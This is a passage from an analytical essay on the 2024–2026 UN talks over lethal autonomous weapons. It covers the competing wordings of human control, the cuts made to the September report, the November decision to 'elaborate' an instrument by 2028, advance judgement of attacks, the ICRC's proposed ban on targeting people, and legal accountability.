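The draft would permit a timer in both places. It calls for a weapon that people can deactivate in good time "and/or" one that destroys or disables itself. A robot that nobody can recall would therefore meet this measure if it eventually switched itself off, even though a bus could drive into the village long before then.

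### Judgement, involvement and command

"Context-appropriate" lets the amount of supervision vary with the place and the weapon, as "appropriate" does in the American directive. The directive requires human judgement but doesn't mention control. If a captain studies a field, activates the robot and then loses the link, the captain has exercised judgement, but it is debatable whether the captain still has control. The boundary and the time limit still apply, but the captain can't affect what happens within them.

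According to another delegation in a United Nations transcript, Britain has suggested "context-appropriate human involvement". Involvement alone is the loosest of these terms, since a clerk who types in the coordinates is involved. The chair's July 2024 draft paired the word with judgement and stated that a weapon needing "only nominal human input after activation" lacked both. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), from the British campaign group Article 36, supported that sentence because it closed a loophole. Without it, an army could add a button for someone to press and claim that a human was involved.

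The Australian phrase "meaningful human command" comes from researchers, first Devitt and then Hepworth and colleagues, and is not a government's negotiating position. It is the standard that the captain who has lost the link to the robot would meet most easily, because the captain set the purpose and limits beforehand, though Devitt would also require practice with the robot.

By September the Geneva phrase had become "control and human judgement", in which "human" describes only the judgement. Greece preferred the old order but, according to a United Nations transcript, accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In January, Human Rights Watch had argued in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the exact term mattered less than an explicit ban on weapons that lack such control. The draft required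 states to ensure control, but didn't make clear that they must give up a weapon without it. Settling that point seems a better use of negotiators' time than choosing between these phrases, because a government could defend the same robot under any of them.

### September's cuts

The September report is weaker than the drafts. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation into the final day, when American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, almost twice the number in many other delegations. The American and Russian diplomats removed requirements for the weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

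The last of these cuts matters most for delegation. The provision would have ruled out the robot that could attack any tank if "review" meant looking at each target, but it would have changed little if approving a list of target types in advance was enough. To know what they were agreeing to, the negotiators would have had to settle whether the required judgement can be made in advance.

Austria complained to a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, but the United States praised the paragraphs on control and judgement as a critical advance. Human Rights Watch still considered the remaining text a sufficient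 basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### The decision of 21 November

The CCW's members met again in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

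The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by a writer for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

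The members agreed on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it more negatively (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

The main governments had explained their positions in September.

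- **The United States** wanted more work on how existing law applies, voluntary exchanges about national practice, and probably several more years with more meetings in each.
- **Russia** saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war, and wants each state to choose its own form of human control.
- **China** welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a next step acceptable to everyone. Its short statement did not mention a binding treaty.
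- **Austria** argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. They could move faster there, but Russia and the United States, which are building the weapons that worry the treaty's supporters, could stay away. South Africa, which also wants negotiations, warned in September that moving them out of the CCW could divide countries further. Until states agree on stricter rules, commanders using armed robots must follow the existing law of war and national policy.

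### Judging an attack in advance

One argument for allowing commanders to judge attacks in advance is that they already do so with ordinary weapons. An artillery officer considers the target, the civilians nearby and the likely damage before firing, and can't reconsider while the shell is in the air. The law assesses that decision on the information reasonably available at the time. A captain who knows what is in a field, allows a robot to attack only tanks and limits that permission to ten minutes can arguably make the same assessments once for the whole period.

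Turkey joined the September consensus with a similar understanding of the text. Its delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the text doesn't require constant direct human control and allows autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised. Italy also understood that people can exercise control "directly or indirectly". In 2025, the chair had asked the group whether people could exercise that control before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

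Article 36 points out the weakness in the artillery comparison. A captain who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where, while an artillery officer knows all of this apart from the scatter of the shells. The captain is approving a description of possible attacks, and has to judge whether every attack that fits it would be lawful.

That judgement also goes out of date. Suppose that civilians enter an area at random, on average once every *T* minutes, and that the robot's permission lasts *t* minutes. Then

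> chance that someone enters while the robot is armed = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

If someone enters the village street every 10 minutes on average, there is a 63% chance that someone arrives during a ten-minute permission, and almost a 10% chance during a one-minute permission. If someone gets through the fence of the empty zone once in 30 days on average, the chance of an arrival during a six-hour permission is about 0.8%. An arrival is therefore less than a tenth as likely during six hours in the zone as during one minute in the village.

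The numbers are invented, and people in a war don't arrive at random. Shelling can drive a whole village into the fields within minutes, and the robot's own first shot might make people flee. This is a good reason to limit the number of engagements as well as the time, so that the captain has to look again after the first shot.

### A family and a surrender

Suppose the captain lets the robot attack the Northern Brigade's tanks and soldiers in the field for ten minutes. The link fails after three minutes, and this robot continues on its own, unlike the one in the timetable at the bridge.

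In the fourth minute, a family runs out of the wood and past one of the tanks. The tank is still a lawful target, so the captain's judgement about distinction holds, but the judgement about proportionality doesn't, because the captain expected no civilians. Engineers can partly prepare for this with a rule that the robot holds its fire whenever anyone on foot is within, say, 100 metres of a target. The robot would have to detect people but not work out who they are. Enemy infantry walking beside their tanks would also keep the robot from firing, which many captains would dislike, but that mistake would at least be safer for the family.

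A soldier the robot has been tracking may drop his rifle and raise his hands. The rule about people on foot would protect him only if it barred the robot from firing at soldiers at all. Evacuating the field, fencing it and permitting the robot to fire only for short periods make it less likely that a civilian will be there, but any enemy soldier may surrender, and the robot's fire makes surrender more likely. The software would have to recognise surrender from a camera image, as well as a man too badly wounded to raise his hands.

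Defenders of advance judgement can reply that the duty to call off the attack never arose, because the captain had lost the picture and couldn't see the man, just as a distant gunner can't see a man raise his hands under shellfire. But the army chose a weapon that could go on selecting targets with nobody watching. The robot also aimed at this particular man after he had surrendered, with his raised hands in its camera's view, whereas the gunner had aimed at a place and fired before the surrender.

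So advance judgement can work for tanks in an area the army has really emptied. It works badly for soldiers anywhere.

### A ban on targeting people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, supports a similar limit. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The first criterion resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty against those mines. The ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which either kind of autonomous weapon would pose no significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

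Another of its reasons is that police forces might adopt weapons built to find and shoot people, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. A further one is that armed groups and criminals might get hold of these weapons.

The ICRC would restrict the objects that autonomous weapons may target to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The military status of such objects doesn't change quickly. By contrast, an army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but the bus may be back on its normal route by the time the weapon detects it. The ICRC points out that earlier drafts contained the restriction and asks states to restore it.

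These proposals still let a commander judge an attack on tanks in advance and don't require a person to approve each shot. They exclude the targets whose legal status can change fastest while no one is monitoring them.

In a report quoted in *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres makes a broader moral objection, calling machines' autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". Someone who accepts this would reject the robot in the field even if it recognised every surrender. But if only the number of unlawful deaths matters, judging the robot requires comparing its error rate with that of frightened infantrymen. Russia's claim that such weapons reduce harm depends on that comparison, as did Arkin's hope for robots that behave better than soldiers. The September statement gave no figures for it, and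 the ICRC's paper gives no error rates.

The ban would make autonomous robots easier to destroy. Infantry could walk up to a robot that may fire only at tanks and put a grenade under it. Because the ban would apply only to autonomous fire, a remote operator could still shoot them, as at the Ukrainian crossroads, unless the enemy had jammed the radio first. The ban would also leave tank crews at risk. Men climbing out of a hatch to surrender could be killed if the robot attacked their tank, even if it never aimed at them.

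### Who answers for the attack

The GGE on LAWS draft is firm that the law of war places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that people can't transfer their responsibility to a weapon. A captain therefore can't defend an unlawful attack by saying that the robot chose the target. This settles who owes the legal duties, but it doesn't show that a court could convict anyone for breaking them.

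Lawyers often turn first to command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under the commander's effective control. This requires that the commander knew of the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them or report them for prosecution. The United States and Russia don't belong to the court, but the doctrine is much older than the statute.

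Command responsibility presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a robot can't commit one. If a robot kills a surrendering soldier, there may be no crime that its commander failed to prevent. Prosecutors would have to examine the commander's own decision to activate the robot, and the result would depend on what the commander knew.

- If the captain knew that the software couldn't recognise surrender and that enemy soldiers in the field were giving up, the case against the captain would be strong.
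- If the captain relied on a test report that had left out wounded men, the fault lies with the testers. But war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness, and careless testing falls short of both.
- If the tests were thorough and the robot made a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, probably no one committed a crime.

In ordinary war, soldiers make honest mistakes for which nobody goes to prison. Delegating engagement decisions to robots adds to the cases in which somebody was careless but a court can't easily hold them responsible. When a gunner shoots a surrendering man, investigators can ask the gunner what was visible through the sight. When a robot does, the carelessness may have been spread among a programmer, a testing team and an official who signed a form two years earlier.

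Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the experts in March that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is too strong in the case of the captain who knew about the surrenders, because a court could punish the captain for activating the robot even if the captain had no control afterwards. The claim is more convincing in the case of the careless tests. In den Bosch was more guarded when he spoke to Reuters that month. ThePrint reports that he described a disagreement between states that consider existing law sufficient and others that want new rules to close "supposed accountability gaps".

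A state owes reparation for violations by its armed forces, whether or not it convicts anyone, so a victim's family could receive compensation. This puts little pressure on individual programmers or captains unless the state passes some of the cost to the people who decide which weapons to buy.

The December draft proposes understandable screens, training and procedures for investigating incidents to reduce the problem. France told the September meeting that the practical side of accountability still needed work. Armies could do part of this work before 2028 by storing a record with every permission to fire, showing who granted it, what that person had seen of the battlefield, and who had certified the software for that kind of target.
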